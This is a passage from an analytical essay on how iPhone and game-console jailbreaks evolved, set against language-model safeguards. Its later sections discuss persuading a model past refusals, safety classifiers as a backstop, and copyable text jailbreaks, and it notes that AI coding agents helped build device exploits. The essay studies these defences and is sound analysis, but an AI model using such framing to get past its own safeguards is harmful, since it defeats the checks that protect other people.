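With checkm8, hobbyists no longer had to find a new way into the boot process for each version of iOS. But it was less convenient than evasi0n because the owner had to connect the phone to a computer after every restart. On the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, users of palera1n, a later jailbreak based on checkm8, also had to turn off the passcode and Face ID, a serious drawback on a phone in daily use.

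The checkm8 flaw became less important on iPhones when Apple stopped releasing new versions of iOS for the affected models. The last of these, the iPhone 8 and iPhone X, did not get iOS 17 in September 2023, almost four years after checkm8 appeared. By comparison, Apple had broken the evasi0n jailbreak in 42 days. The old phones can still be jailbroken, but they can't run anything newer than iOS 16. Once their owners moved to phones with pointer authentication and the Page Protection Layer, these newer defences began to affect most of the jailbreaking community.

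The same exploit worked for longer on other products. iClarified lists the first Apple TV 4K as open to a checkm8 jailbreak on tvOS 26, which the device can run because Apple kept updating it. Long software support is mostly good for owners, but it also extends the time that a flaw in the chip gives access to current software.

Apple is now partway through the same process with a second flaw. On 18 June 2026 the security team Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM in the A12 and A13, the chips in which Apple had fixed the flaw behind checkm8. Gizchina's *Apple's Newest Unpatchable Exploit Hits iPhone XR to iPhone 11* (2026) reports that the A11 and older chips are not affected because their design is different.

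iClarified calls usbliter8 a proof of concept, since it is not a jailbreak that an owner can simply install. However, Cyber Security News reported in August that researchers had used it to run a jailbroken iOS 27 on an iPhone 11 Pro, with a cable, special hardware and a good deal of preparation.

### Memory Integrity Enforcement

In September 2025, Apple introduced its most ambitious defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. It targets memory corruption, the class of flaw behind most serious attacks on phones. Memory corruption can occur, for example, when a program writes past the end of one block of memory into the next (a buffer overflow) or keeps using a block after the system has reassigned it (a use-after-free).

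Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence with two parts. The first is software that Apple had introduced in iOS 15 and iOS 17, which sorts blocks of memory by purpose so that an attacker can't easily put one kind of data where a program expects another. The second is a check in the A19 chip. The system gives each small block a secret tag, and a program can reach the block only with a matching tag. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so a write that runs past the edge of its block fails. The system also changes the tag when it reuses a block, so an old pointer fails too. The chip checks the tag immediately, because a delay would give attackers an opening.

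Apple's own attack team tried to defeat the design from 2020 to 2025. It took exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to rebuild them for phones with the new protection. None could be made to work again, even when the team swapped in new flaws. The protection still misses a few kinds of flaw, such as an overflow that stays inside a single block of memory and so never reaches a different tag. Apple considers such flaws extremely rare and seldom enough for a complete attack.

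Apple ran this test on its own product, but there is some outside support. ElcomSoft sells tools that extract data from phones, so it has good reason to want them to work. It reports in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* that its extraction software works on devices with chips older than the A19 and M5 but fails on those two generations, which are the first to have Memory Integrity Enforcement.

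Apple says it built these defences mainly to stop companies that sell spyware, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars and are each used against a few people. Hobbyists had to get past the same defences, even though they had far less money than the attackers Apple had in mind.

In May 2026 the security team Calif demonstrated a kernel exploit on a Mac with an M5 chip, despite the new protection. Calif argues that such defences make exploitation harder where a vendor can't prevent it, and Apple writes that there is "no such thing as perfect security". It is unclear how much harder they make it. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) reports that Calif wrote the exploit in five days with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Five days of work by an expert team is not everything an attack requires, and a Mac does not enforce the iPhone's rule that all code must be signed. Still, if AI keeps reducing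 the labour, Apple may lose part of the advantage it spent five years building.

### From single flaws to whole classes

The patch for evasi0n fixed four flaws that Apple knew about. The Page Protection Layer limits what an attacker gains from a kernel flaw unknown to Apple, and memory tags can prevent the attacker from exploiting such a flaw at all. Apple no longer has to learn about each flaw before defending against it, which is a large advantage when the people who find flaws keep them secret.

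The broader defences take longer to deploy, though. Apple can send a patch to every supported phone within weeks, but tag checking took years to design and needs a new chip, so people get it only when they replace their phones. Apple has therefore kept patching individual flaws. For example, iOS 26.3 fixed a memory corruption flaw that attackers may already have used against specific people (Apple, *About the security content of iOS 26.3 and iPadOS 26.3*).

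Removing a class of flaw also requires defining it. A chip can check whether a tag matches without any information about the program's purpose, but no comparable check exists for a harmful request to a language model. The Page Protection Layer is a more promising precedent for models because it is a separate component that keeps enforcing a rule after the main system has been compromised. A safety classifier can do the same, though less reliably, after a user has persuaded the model not to refuse.

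### What people can jailbreak in late 2026

On 7 August 2026, Fröder released Dopamine 3.0, the first public jailbreak for iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026) reports that this was 326 days after iOS 26 came out. The jailbreak covered only iOS 26.0 and 26.0.1, on devices with A12 or A13 chips. Apple had already released later versions, so the jailbreak mostly helped people who had deliberately not updated.

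The release partly disproved iDownloadBlog's 2025 claim that jailbreaking was finished as a hobby, made when no public jailbreak worked on anything newer than iOS 16. The table shows the situation as iClarified reported it in August 2026.

| iPhone | Chip | Newest iOS version with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 6s, 7, SE (1st generation) | A9, A10 | 15.8.8 |
| 8, X | A11 | 16.7.16 |
| XS, XR | A12 | 18.7.1 |
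| 11, SE (2nd generation) | A13 | 26.0.1 |
| 12, 13, 14, 15, SE (3rd generation) | A14 to A17 Pro | 17.3.1 |
| 16, 17 | A18, A19 | none |

The iPhone 16 has no public jailbreak although it lacks Memory Integrity Enforcement, so this new defence can't be the only reason the iPhone 17 has none. The switch to the Secure Page Table Monitor doesn't fully explain the pattern either, because it came with the A15, and the sharp drop in the table comes one generation earlier, between the A13 and the A14.

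The absence of a public jailbreak is also weak evidence that a professional team can't make one. In October 2026 Calif showed a jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1 at the Hexacon conference in Paris. It survived a restart, which WinFuture reports nobody had achieved on current Apple hardware since iOS 9. AI models, including some from Anthropic, helped the team analyse Apple's software and find errors in its own work. Later that month Calif jailbroke the new iPhone Duo within hours of its launch, according to GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026). Calif released no tool for owners. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) reports that Apple fixed the flaws behind the Duo jailbreak in iOS 27.2, released on 26 October, days after the demonstration.

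On 3 November Calif published a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that gives people such as journalists and politicians extra protection. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, reports that the attack began with a malicious file and that the jailbreak remained after the team updated the phone to iOS 27.2. A patch can protect other phones from a known flaw without removing an attacker from a phone that is already compromised.

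## Why did some consoles fall within weeks while others held for years?

Apple releases an iPhone with a new chip almost every year, so a hardware flaw affects a shrinking share of its customers. A console maker sells much the same machine for most of a decade, and the last unit must run every game the first one ran, so the maker has less room to correct a bad design. Even so, the Xbox One resisted jailbreaking for more than twelve years, compared with a month for the Wii.

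| Console | On sale from | Time held | Kind of failure | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wii | November 2006 | 1 month | flawed boot code, many software flaws | nine updates in three years |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | 4 years | exposed signing key | updates, which could not recover the key |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | over 12 years | physical attack on the boot ROM | no fix possible for the affected consoles |
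| Switch | March 2017 | about 1 year | boot ROM flaw | revised hardware |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | almost 6 years | flaws in updatable software | updates, online restrictions |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | 16 months | flaws in updatable software | app withdrawn, update |

These times don't all measure the same event. The Wii's month ends when hobbyists first ran Linux on it. The PlayStation 5's six years end with a jailbreak that worked on most consoles, though people had found narrower exploits earlier. The choice of event greatly affects how long a console seems to have held. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about Microsoft's work on the Xbox One, Tony Chen (2019) said that both that console and the PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without a crack, longer than any earlier console. Chen was counting only cracks that enabled piracy or cheating. The PlayStation 4's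 security had certainly been broken by then, since fail0verflow had been adapting Linux to run on it since 2015.

### The Wii and the PlayStation 3

The Wii had a boot ROM and used public-key cryptography, the technique behind digital signatures, but neither kept hobbyists out for long, and Nintendo then relied on patches. Bushing and colleagues, whose hacks were among those Nintendo targeted, counted nine firmware updates in three years, with "1 real feature" in total. Hobbyists kept finding new ways in, and by December 2010 the group had marked even the latest update as broken on its timeline.

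Of the 73 million consoles sold by then, 30 million had a vulnerable bootloader. The other 43 million were presumably made after Nintendo fixed it. The Homebrew Channel had a million users, far fewer than the number of vulnerable consoles.

Sony's design for the PlayStation 3 had more layers. Each stage of the start-up checked the next, a hypervisor ran beneath the operating system, and an isolated processor core handled the decryption keys. Bushing and colleagues examined each layer and found that several did not protect the others.

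PSJailbreak, the USB device from August 2010, led to piracy even though it gave users control of only the operating system that ran the games, not the hypervisor or the isolated core. The hypervisor did not check whether anyone had altered the operating system or the games, so an altered operating system could start copied games. The isolated core did not prevent this either, because it would decrypt Sony's own code for anyone who controlled the main processor. Sony fixed the flaw the device used, but a leaked service program then let owners go back to an older version of the software.

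The final break came from a mistake in how Sony signed its software, not from a flaw in any of these layers. To make each signature, Sony combined its private key with a second number, which should have been random and different every time. Sony reused the same number, so anyone with two signatures could work out the private key and use it to sign any software. The console's signature check still worked as designed, but it could no longer distinguish Sony's software from anyone else's.

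The most damaging flaw in the PlayStation 3 was in Sony's signing procedure, not in the console itself. Sony could start signing correctly, but it couldn't make the exposed key secret again. Replacing the key was also hard, because Sony couldn't update the first links of the start-up chain on consoles it had already sold.

### Two generations of Switch

Nintendo's original Switch had a flaw in its boot ROM, which researchers published in 2018, about a year after launch. As with checkm8 on the iPhone, no update could remove the flaw from consoles people already owned, though Nintendo corrected the hardware in later units. Trent's 2019 talk, *The Power of Physical Access*, used the Switch as its main example to argue that copy protection always fails against someone who has the device in hand.

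Jailbreaking doesn't seem to have hurt Nintendo's sales. The Switch eventually sold 157 million units and 1.6 billion games. Walker (2026), in *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One*, writes that tens of millions of people owned a Switch they could have jailbroken and that "vanishingly few" did. Walker gives no count, so this is an impression, though it fits the Wii figures.

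The Switch 2 had a very different first break. On 18 October 2026 the developer Sammy Hajhamid published a jailbreak that needed no extra hardware inside the console. Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*, believed it was the first of its kind. OpenAI's coding agent Codex did part of the work. Hajhamid had connected Codex to the console and hoped it would manage the whole thing alone, but it didn't, and the jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. (Codex did later modify a Mario Kart game in a day.)

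The result was limited because modified code does not remain once the owner turns the console off (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*). The method also depended on a programming app from Nintendo's store, which Nintendo appears to have removed within days, according to a 23 October report (Doolan, 2026, *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). Hackers could copy games off the console by 26 October, but an update had closed the flaw by 10 November, about three weeks after Hajhamid's post.

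Walker's view that the next Switch 2 jailbreak could be many years away seems too confident. Nintendo did well to close this one quickly, but if one developer with an AI agent needed only two weeks, others will probably try the same approach on the patched version.

### The Xbox One's $600 target

Chen's team assumed that the console's owner was the attacker, whereas PC security engineers usually trust the owner. Console makers often sell the machine below cost and earn the money back on games, so an owner who copies games directly threatens the business. That owner can also open the case and attach anything to the circuit board.

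The team therefore decided to trust only the main chip. Its 28-nanometre features were so small that altering them would cost far more than any owner would spend. The console treated everything else, including its hard disk and memory, as potentially hostile. A separate security processor on the chip controlled start-up and prevented owners from going back to old software. It made each key available only at the stage that needed it.

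Chen's team tried to make attacks expensive rather than impossible. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), written by people who attended a similar talk, Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games. That is about $600 at $60 a game. An owner who would pirate fewer than ten games would lose money by paying for the attack.

Nintendo has sold 1.6 billion games for 157 million Switch consoles, or about ten games per console. If Xbox owners buy at a similar rate, the target equals everything a typical owner would spend on games. Heavy players buy more, and they are the most likely to want pirated copies.

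The target makes sense only as a cost per console. A research team may spend years on the first break, but that effort stops mattering if the result is a program anyone can download for free. If the break instead requires a chip soldered to the board, every owner has to pay for one. A model jailbreak that works as a piece of text is like the downloadable program, because anyone can copy it.

The Xbox One was later broken twice, but its design limited the damage, whereas on the PlayStation 3 control of one layer had been enough for piracy. In 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released a kernel exploit called Collateral Damage for the Xbox One and its successors, the Series X and Series S. De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* explains that it gave full control of the virtual machine that runs apps, a sealed-off environment within the console. One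 of its developers said it was not a jailbreak, because Microsoft's official developer mode already gave users control of the same environment. Microsoft patched the flaw, withdrew the app that the exploit relied on and blocked it from running, as Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records.

The second break went much deeper, giving control of the whole console. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated it at the RE//verse conference in March 2026. The attack targets the boot ROM, disturbing the chip's power supply so that the chip makes errors as it starts, and no update can fix the flaw. Gaasedelen first had to build new measuring tools because the chip's operation was so hard to observe.

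The abstract of the RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) explains why the attack targeted the boot ROM despite the difficulty. Microsoft had protected every layer above it separately and could replace any of them. Breaking one version of the software did not let an attacker read or run the next. Only the boot ROM was permanent, and Microsoft had kept it very small and built in countermeasures against this kind of attack.

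The break has changed little for owners. TechSpot judges the practical threat to Microsoft limited because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One. A commenter in the thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* adds that the attack works only on the 2013 model, since later chips have more protection, and that somebody would have to make and sell an add-on chip before it could be widely used. Nobody has put a price on such a chip, but it would cost something, so Chen's target may still be met even though the console has lost its reputation for being unhackable.

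### The PlayStation 5 in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, hackers released a PlayStation 5 jailbreak called Relapse. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reports that it takes less than a minute and works on most versions of the console's software, but not 14.00, which Sony had released a couple of weeks earlier. Users could play copied games released that same month. Relapse costs an owner nothing, compared with Chen's target of $600 per console.

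Sony had released a fix, version 14.00, before Relapse came out. But most PlayStation 5 consoles in shops still had older software, so a buyer could jailbreak one before connecting it to the internet.

Sony released version 14.10 in early October, with security fixes it did not describe. On 19 October, a modder known as Gezine posted a video that seemed to show 14.10 jailbroken too, but did not release the method. Two days later, Sony released 14.20. Its release note mentioned only clearer messages on some screens, but in *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End*, Barr (2026) suspects it was another attempt to stop the jailbreaks and expects the hackers to have a good chance against 14.20 too.

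### Keeping modified consoles offline

Sony also decides which consoles may sign in to the PlayStation Network, its service for online play and purchases. Most players want that access, so Sony has a defense even if every protection on the device fails.

It can do this in two ways. One is to refuse every console with old software. In mid-October a user on a PlayStation 5 hacking forum showed that a console on version 14.00 could no longer sign in without updating to 14.10. Sony had not confirmed the rule when SecurityDog's *Jailbreak-PS5 verliert offenbar den PSN-Zugang, was geht noch?* (2026) described the consequences. Updating reportedly removes the ability to install the jailbreak. Without the update, an owner loses the store and most multiplayer games, and perhaps some single-player games if the console can't check their licences. GAMINGbible's *PS5 owners will lose access to PSN* (2026)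 connects the rule with the coming release of Grand Theft Auto VI, which Sony had good reason to protect from piracy.

The other way is to ban a particular console or account. Lenta.ru's *Sony начала блокировать консоли PlayStation 5* (2026) cites a Brazilian report that Sony had blocked one owner's modified console. PlayGround.ru's *Сообщается о блокировке взломанных консолей PS5* reports that Sony also blocks the accounts linked to such consoles once they go online. Neither gives a total, so the scale of the bans is unclear.

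The version rule inconveniences honest owners only slightly, because they can satisfy it with a free update. A ban harms its target much more, since an account may hold years of purchases. That makes it a stronger deterrent, but also more damaging when Sony bans someone by mistake. To ban someone, Sony also has to recognise a modified console from the information it sends, and a hacker who controls the console has some control over that information.

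Neither measure affects people who are content to play copied games offline. Walker notes that owners of the original Switch could use its unfixable flaw freely as long as they stayed off Nintendo's online services. Console makers push some of these people to update by making new games require recent software. People who examine game files say that Grand Theft Auto VI will need at least version 14.10 on the PlayStation 5. Such a requirement works only until somebody publishes a jailbreak for that version, and Gezine may already have had one.

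The developer of a hosted language model doesn't have this gap in its defences. Nobody can use the model offline, so a banned user loses the whole product. But they can still open another account, which is cheaper than buying another console.

### Design or attention?

Each layer of the Xbox One enforced its own rules, so an attacker who controlled the apps still had to get past other layers to reach the games. The PlayStation 3 also had many layers, but they relied on each other to do the checking, or on one key that Sony had failed to keep secret. The designs that lasted did not have more layers than the others.

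How long a console held also depended on how much of its design the manufacturer could replace after a break. Nintendo repaired the Switch 2 in three weeks because the flaw was in software, but it could never repair the early units of the original Switch. Every console has some code that can't be changed, and Microsoft kept the Xbox One's to a minimum. Being able to replace software isn't always enough, though. Sony replaced the PlayStation 5's faulty software, but the replacement reached many consoles too late.

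A rival explanation is that some consoles lasted because hardly anybody attacked them. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, argues that this lack of interest was the Xbox One's best defence. Nearly all of its games were also available on PC, so pirates could get them elsewhere. For $19, Microsoft let any owner switch on a developer mode and run homebrew, which removed hobbyists' main reason to break in. The post mistakes the exploit's name for the researcher's, so its details need some caution, but the argument is reasonable.

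Older consoles fit this pattern too. The first Xbox was hacked in four months, and Linux programmers, homebrew developers and pirates all had reasons to attack it. Sony officially supported Linux on the rival PlayStation 2, which kept Linux programmers from attacking it.

Nobody has counted how many people tried to break each console. Writers usually infer the level of interest from how long the console held, so the claim that interest explains the difference can't be tested. Even where interest was plainly high, it does not predict the times very well. The Wii and the PlayStation 5 were both popular and attractive to pirates, yet the Wii fell in a month and the PlayStation 5 went almost six years before a jailbreak worked on most units.

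How soon a console is first broken probably depends in good part on how much attention skilled attackers give it. If ten people with Gaasedelen's skill had started on the Xbox One in 2014, it would probably have fallen before 2026. But their attack would still have needed special hardware for each console and would not have worked on later models. Design has much more effect than attention on how useful a break is to other owners and whether the vendor can undo it. Those questions arguably matter more to a vendor than the date of the first break, since a break that only its discoverer can use does little harm.

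AI tools may soon make it easier to tell whether a console held because of its design or because few skilled hackers wanted to break it. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes "script kiddies" (people who run attacks they couldn't write themselves) using AI to take consoles apart. If AI can replace scarce skilled labour, a lack of interest from skilled hackers will no longer protect a console. Hackers broke into the PlayStation 5 and the Switch 2 within a month of each other that autumn, but as of late October they had not broken into the Xbox Series X or S. Barr gives much of the credit to Microsoft's friendlier treatment of players, including a plan to give people digital licences for games they own on disc. But these consoles also use design features from the Xbox One, and so far either explanation fits. If modders use the same AI tools on the Series X and fail, the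 case for design will be much stronger.

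## How did the device contests end?

iPhone jailbreaking shrank from something millions of owners did to a small hobby. Console jailbreaking never went away, and every new machine starts the contest again. Apple's defences account for part of the difference, but the dates suggest that iPhone owners began losing interest before the strongest defences existed.

### What the jailbreakers said

In 2017 Vice asked some of the people who had built iPhone jailbreaking what had become of it. Nicholas Allegra, who had taken over JailbreakMe, a website that jailbroke visitors' phones, replied, "I feel like jailbreak's basically dead at this point."

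Jay Freeman, who ran the Cydia store, described the decline of jailbreaking as a "death spiral". Early users got features that were almost the reason to own the phone, he said, but by 2017 users got "a small minor modification". As fewer people jailbroke their phones, fewer developers wrote anything interesting for them, which gave the remaining users less reason to stay and led more of them to leave.

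Freeman had also stopped recommending jailbreaking to people he met. Redmond Pie quotes a Reddit post in which he called the process broken, painful and "awkwardly dangerous", and said he thought the community would have been better off if nobody had jailbroken iOS 10. His account is more credible because he ran the community's main store and had a strong reason to say the opposite.

In December 2016, Luca Todesco, then 19, jailbroke a reporter's fully updated iPhone 7 by connecting it to his computer and typing a couple of commands. No public jailbreak existed for that version of iOS, and Todesco had no plans to publish his method, which might have sold for as much as a million dollars. A month later he announced that he would stop making public jailbreaks after one more release, and blamed the "idiocy" of a community that pestered him for release dates. Almost six years later, in October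 2022, he said that Apple was "seriously winning".

Together, these accounts offer four explanations for the decline: Apple copied the best features, developers lost their audience, skilled people found better uses for their skills, and the phone became harder to break. All four are probably partly true, so the useful question is which came first.

### The order of events

vale.rocks' *Ode to Gaolbreaking* includes a graph of Google searches for iOS jailbreaking from 2007 to March 2026. The table sets it against the other dates.

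| Year | Users and hobbyists | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Cydia opens | App Store opens |
| 2012 | search interest peaks | |
| 2013 | evasi0n gets seven million downloads in four days; searches begin a slow decline | patches evasi0n after 42 days |
| 2017 | two large Cydia repositories close | |
| 2018 | | introduces pointer authentication |
| 2019 | checkm8 opens hundreds of millions of devices | |
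| 2020 | searches level off | |
| 2023 | | drops the last checkm8 iPhones from new iOS versions |
| 2025 | | introduces Memory Integrity Enforcement |

The strongest hardware defences came too late to have started the decline. Pointer authentication arrived six years after searches peaked, and Memory Integrity Enforcement arrived thirteen years after the peak.

Earlier hardening is a more plausible explanation. Ivan Krstić, then Apple's head of security, said in 2016 that a jailbreak needed between five and ten distinct vulnerabilities. The evasi0n jailbreak had already used at least five in 2013, so the number per jailbreak doesn't seem to have changed much while interest was falling. But each vulnerability may well have become harder to find.

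The App Store alone doesn't explain the timing well either, because searches kept rising for four years after it opened. Some of that rise must have come from rapidly growing iPhone sales, but many owners evidently still wanted something the store didn't offer.

The smaller features that Apple added later are more plausible. vale.rocks mentions dark mode and placing icons anywhere on the screen, but Apple introduced these only in 2019 and 2024, respectively. Others came at about the right time. Apple added a quick settings panel in 2013, and widgets and third-party keyboards in 2014.

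checkm8 provides something close to an experiment. In 2019 it suddenly made a huge number of phones easy to jailbreak, whatever version of iOS they ran. If difficulty had been the main thing keeping people away, searches should have recovered. The graph shows a slow decline to 2020 and then a flat line. The experiment isn't a clean one, because checkm8 was inconvenient and left out the newest phones. It may have slowed the decline. But it did not bring the audience back.

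Google's graph is an imperfect measure of interest because it shows a topic's share of all searches, not the number of people interested. People also search more when there is a new jailbreak to install, so a shortage of jailbreaks would have reduced searches. The shortage probably made the later decline worse, but it can't easily explain why the decline began. iDownloadBlog's *With iOS 26 over the horizon* recalls that releases became noticeably rarer around iOS 9, which came out in 2015, three years after searches peaked.

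The Cydia closures also suggest that the audience for jailbreaking dwindled before the exploits ran out. TNW's *iPhone jailbreaking is pretty much over* (November 2017) reported that the ModMyi and ZodTTD/MacCiti repositories, two major sources of apps and tweaks, had shut down. Nobody had jailbroken iOS 11 by then, but hobbyists soon did, and they later jailbroke iOS 12, 13 and 14.

### How one cause fed another

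Freeman's spiral needs something to start it, but once Apple had drawn some users away from jailbreaking by copying its features, the spiral could continue without further effort from Apple.

Developers earned money from their users, so they were sensitive to losing them. In 2011 Freeman put Cydia's audience at 4.5 million people a week and its revenue at $250,000 a year, or about six cents per weekly user, which left the business little room to shrink. Vice writes that Cydia was bringing in millions of dollars at its height, though that may include the developers' share. By the time iOS 18 came out in 2024, iDownloadBlog was seeing about one new tweak a week, down from several, and many of the remaining developers were remaking old ones.

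When skilled jailbreakers joined Apple, the community lost their work and Apple gained their advice. iDownloadBlog gives two examples. Linus Henze published Fugu15, the basis of the Dopamine jailbreak, and later joined Apple. A developer known as CoolStar repeatedly teased an iOS 15 jailbreak called Cheyote, lost interest before releasing it, and eventually took a job at Apple too. Some of these people would have stopped anyway once they had to earn a living.

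Private sale is hard to separate from Apple's hardening. When a phone has plenty of flaws, nobody will pay much for any one of them. As Apple removed flaws, the remaining ones became valuable enough that few people would give them away. Todesco said he could jailbreak the iPhone 7 within hours of receiving it because he had found most of the necessary flaws in earlier versions of iOS. He could still break the phone, but it had become hard enough that buyers would pay a lot for his work. Hardening can therefore reduce the number of public jailbreaks well before it stops the best attackers.

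A fall in public jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of security. Spyware companies kept breaking into iPhones while hobbyist jailbreaking declined. When a model developer sees fewer jailbreaks on public forums, the safeguards may have improved, or the people who can still get past them may have stopped publishing.

Most likely, copied features started the decline and Freeman's spiral deepened it. From about 2016, high prices and good jobs reduced the supply of free jailbreaks. Newer hardware defences then made a recovery very difficult, as hobbyists found with iOS 16. So Todesco was right in 2022 that Apple was winning, but by then it faced far fewer hobbyists than in 2012.

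Nobody seems to have surveyed former jailbreakers about why they stopped, so this sequence is based on dates and the memories of people close to the scene. One of them, an iDownloadBlog writer who had jailbroken Apple devices for 15 years, declared in 2025 that "Apple won" and gave Apple's hardening and bounties much of the credit for the shortage of jailbreaks. But the writer had also stopped using a jailbroken phone every day, and admitted that the interest just wasn't there any more.

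### Why consoles don't end the same way

Many console owners want free games from a jailbreak. Sony can't offer those itself, as Apple could with the features of an iPhone tweak, so demand lasts as long as people want to play on the console.

A console contest loses its importance when the vendor no longer depends on the console. Sony could never make the PlayStation 3's signing key secret again, so that console stays open for good, but Sony launched the PlayStation 4 in 2013, and new games and most of the revenue gradually moved there. People go on using such machines long after the vendor has turned to newer ones. *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation* (Hawking, 2026) mentions that hobbyists had just adapted a PlayStation 3 emulator, a program that imitates the older console, to run on the PlayStation 4.

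The contest restarts with each new console. The vendor can correct its worst mistakes in the new hardware, and hackers have to learn a new system. iPhones change less from one year to the next, so Todesco could use flaws he already knew against the iPhone 7, and Apple could build each new defence on the previous one.

| Platform | State in late 2026 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | public jailbreaks for older phones and old iOS versions; none for the iPhone 16 or 17 | users lost interest, then hardware defences prevented a recovery |
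| Wii | open for good | flawed boot code and many software flaws; Nintendo moved to new consoles |
| PlayStation 3 | open for good | Sony could not recover the exposed key; it moved to the PlayStation 4 |
| Xbox One | 2013 model open to a physical attack | hackers broke the boot ROM after newer consoles had largely replaced it |
| Switch | early units open for good | boot ROM flaw; Nintendo revised the hardware, then replaced the console |
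| PlayStation 5 | contest still running | repeated flaws in software that Sony can update |
| Switch 2 | known jailbreak blocked on current software | Nintendo could update the faulty software |

The last two rows could change within weeks. mobiFlip's *Nintendo Switch 2* (2026) reported on 22 October that the new jailbreak worked on the console's latest software, version 23.0.1. By November, version 23.5.0 had severely limited homebrew and game mods, according to Müller's *Nintendo schließt entscheidende Lücke*.

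A console maker can afford to stop defending an old generation because the lock protected revenue, which now comes from newer consoles. Model safeguards mostly protect other people, who gain nothing when the developer's customers switch to a newer model. An old model that can help with an attack remains useful to attackers until defenders can counter what it makes possible. The developer of a hosted model can shut the old one down, whereas Sony can't take back every PlayStation 3 it sold.

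### Does AI reopen the contests?

AI has already transformed decompilation, a related hobby in which people rebuild a program's readable source code from the finished program. Like jailbreaking, it involves working out how software functions when its maker has kept the code secret, but it doesn't require breaking a console's lock. Fans do it to study old games, modify them or run them on a PC. In "matching" decompilation, the strictest form, the rebuilt code has to produce exactly the original program, so a computer can check every bit of progress.

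The website decomp.dev tracked these projects until its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced on 15 October 2026 that it would close. Encounter explained that a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra speed up the work significantly when a person guides them and reviews the code (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*).

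VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) reports that Encounter objected to how some people used AI, not to AI itself. They copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and contributed little or nothing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working PC versions while the volunteers were still decompiling the game. The site had displayed each project's progress as a kind of game, to keep people motivated when every fraction of a percent took effort. Encounter wrote that with AI doing the work, this became "a hollow numbers game".

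On the iPhone, the jailbreaking community and its output had declined together, but in decompilation, output rose sharply while the community fell apart. If AI can supply the skill, a vendor can't assume that hacking will stop when the experienced hackers leave.

A similar quarrel broke out over the PlayStation 5 a month earlier. *Drama Around A PS5 Exploit, AI-Coding, Linux, And GTA 6* (Zwiezen, 2026) describes how a veteran hacker known as TheFlow had found a flaw in the console's hypervisor and was using it to bring Linux to newer models. TheFlow wanted to keep the flaw secret until after the release of Grand Theft Auto VI, because players would need current software to buy the game and Sony would patch the flaw as soon as it learned of it.

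Another hacker, Jordy, then found the same flaw. He said he had found it independently, using AI tools. TheFlow asked him to wait as well. When a third person found it, Jordy decided that somebody would soon report it for the reward, so he reported it himself on 15 September. TheFlow quit, complaining that the scene was now "a bunch of noobs using LLMs".

Three people found a flaw that one expert had hoped to keep quiet until 2027. If AI makes such rediscovery common, hackers will find more flaws but will struggle to save them for the right moment, because anyone else who finds them may report them to the vendor. In this case, Sony benefited from Jordy's AI tools and the Linux users lost out. But this is one incident, and it isn't clear how the third person found the flaw.

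The console contest shows signs of speeding up. Hawking recalls that hackers used to spend months finding each new exploit, which usually worked only on old software. The Relapse jailbreak, released in late September, worked on a version that Sony had issued in July. Hawking wonders whether AI coding tools are the reason but has no direct evidence. AI's role is clearer in the Switch 2 jailbreak, because the jailbreaker described what Codex did. Even there, Mirchandani (2026) called the result "not a one-click hack" in the headline of *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*.

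On the iPhone, AI has so far helped professionals more visibly than hobbyists. Besides its Mac exploit in May and iPhone jailbreak in October, the security team Calif used AI in August for an attack through screen sharing, according to WinFuture. MacTechNews' *Neuer persistenter, untethered Jailbreak für iOS demonstriert* reports that Calif won't release the iPhone jailbreak to the public and has reported the flaws to Apple or soon will. In *iPhone*, Calif (2026) promised that "everything will be released in due time", but this may mean the technical details rather than a tool owners can use.

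iPhone owners are therefore in much the same position as in 2016, when Todesco had a working jailbreak that they couldn't get. Cheaper AI may let hobbyists build their own, but they would be building it for an audience that has mostly left. Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs to jailbreak an iPhone now that EU regulators have partly opened it up anyway.

AI will probably revive console jailbreaking much more than iPhone jailbreaking, because console owners never lost their motive. A free jailbreak for the newest iPhone would test this. If it drew millions of users in its first week, as evasi0n did in 2013, that would mean difficulty had been holding people back far more than the search data suggests.

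## How do the safeguards on language models work, and how well do they hold?

An iPhone's signature check has one right answer for any piece of software, but a safety classifier has to judge what a request means. It scores the request, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. Wherever the developer sets that threshold, some harmful requests will score below it and some harmless ones above it.

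Whether a request is harmful can also depend on facts outside its text. Anthropic notes that penetration testers do many of the same things as criminals, and that the difference is who does the work and with whose permission. A classifier usually doesn't have either piece of information.

### What happens to a request

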